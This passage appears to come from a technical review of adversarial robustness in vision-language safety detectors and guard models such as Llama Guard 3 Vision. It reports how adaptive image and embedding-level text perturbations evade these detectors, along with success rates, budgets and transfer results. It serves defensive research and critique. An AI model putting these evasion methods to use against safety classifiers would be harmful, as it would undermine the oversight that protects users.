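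On Qwen3-VL-4B, the defence lowers the success rate of the ordinary attack by 32.4 percentage points. Adaptive attacks with a budget of 2 remove a quarter of that benefit. At a budget of 16, they remove about 85% of it, succeeding only 4.8 points less often than the ordinary attack does without a defence. Zhang and colleagues describe the defence as degrading "gracefully", and attack success does rise steadily instead of jumping, but little protection remains at the largest budget.

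The hardened detector lowers the attack's success rate from 59.1% to 51.5%, which restores less than a third of the lost protection. The researchers call it "robustified" but don't explain how they changed it. A common method is adversarial training, which adds perturbed examples with their correct labels to the training data. The researchers also don't say whether the attacker adapted again to the hardened detector. If they only reused inputs made for the original detector, a new attack could succeed more than 51.5% of the time. They report no false positive rate for the hardened version.

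Text attacks improved almost as much as image attacks. On Qwen3-VL-4B, their success rate rose from 29.2% to 55.4%, and the hardened detector reduced it to 48.5%. But the paper doesn't define what a budget of 16 means for text in this test. Elsewhere in the paper, text attacks change the token embeddings directly, and the budget limits the size of the change relative to the original embedding, with a default of 0.1. On that scale, a budget of 16 would allow a change 16 times as large as the embedding. If 16 means 16/255, the limit is 0.063, which is below the default.

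This also prevents a fair comparison between text and images. Ordinary users can't change embeddings directly, so the similar results don't show that real text attacks give attackers as much freedom as image attacks do.

### Comparing the two adaptive tests

| | FlowGuard | In-context study |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | White-box, but optimised a stand-in for the score | Black-box, access not specified |
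| What the researchers varied | Weight on stealth | Perturbation budget |
| Other limits | Pixel budget not given | Number of queries not given |
| Harmful answers counted | Apparently before blocking | After the defence acted |
| Detector accuracy under attack | AUROC | Not reported separately |

The black-box attacker removed most of the defence's benefit despite knowing less than the white-box attacker, who did not find a setting with both high success and a benign anomaly score. However, the two tests count success differently, so this comparison does not show that FlowGuard is the stronger detector.

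FlowGuard might be harder to evade than the CLIP detector because its four numbers come from the protected model's own predictions, which the attacker also needs to control. The CLIP detector is separate from that model, so an image can look harmless to CLIP while still influencing the model's answer. A direct comparison would give both attackers the same pixel budget and count only inputs that pass the detector and obtain a harmful answer. For the CLIP system, it would also have to measure evading the detector separately from overcoming the added examples.

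### Image attacks on larger guard models

Meta attacked its 11-billion-parameter guard, *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (2024), with perturbed images in 100 harmful conversations. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reports that pixel changes limited to 8/255 increased the share of harmful content the guard misclassified from 21% to 70% when it classified the user's prompt. When it classified the model's response instead, the share rose only from 6% to 27%, even with no limit on the pixel changes. A perturbed image does not alter the words of a harmful response, so the guard still has evidence that the attacker cannot easily hide.

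The developers recommended checking both prompts and responses, and using adversarial training. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) later tested robustness training on multimodal models themselves, using white-box image attacks and about 1,200 toxic prompts. Models trained this way produced less toxic text than the baselines at every attack strength, though this does not show how well the same training would protect a small detector.

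In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, an independent group (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has since attacked Llama Guard 3 Vision and three other guards with the opposite aim, altering harmless images so that the guards would flag them. The attacker had white-box access and 2,000 optimisation steps but did not know what question a user would ask about the image. With realistic questions, the attack succeeded 70% to 81% of the time at a budget of 8/255, and 76% to 86% at 16/255. The guards had flagged almost none of these images before they were altered. On Llama Guard, the attack still succeeded 61% to 71% of the time when the images were compressed or blurred before classification.

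This attack is easier than a jailbreak because it only has to change the guard's decision, not get a forbidden answer from the protected model. Images made for one guard fooled another at most 3.7% of the time, which Shi and colleagues attribute to differences between the guards' vision encoders. Keeping a guard's weights secret could therefore help, although an attacker who can query the guard may not need its weights.

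The closest comparison for small detectors is the white-box image attack on HiddenDetect by Fang and colleagues. They were outside researchers, but they were also promoting a competing detector, VLMGuard.
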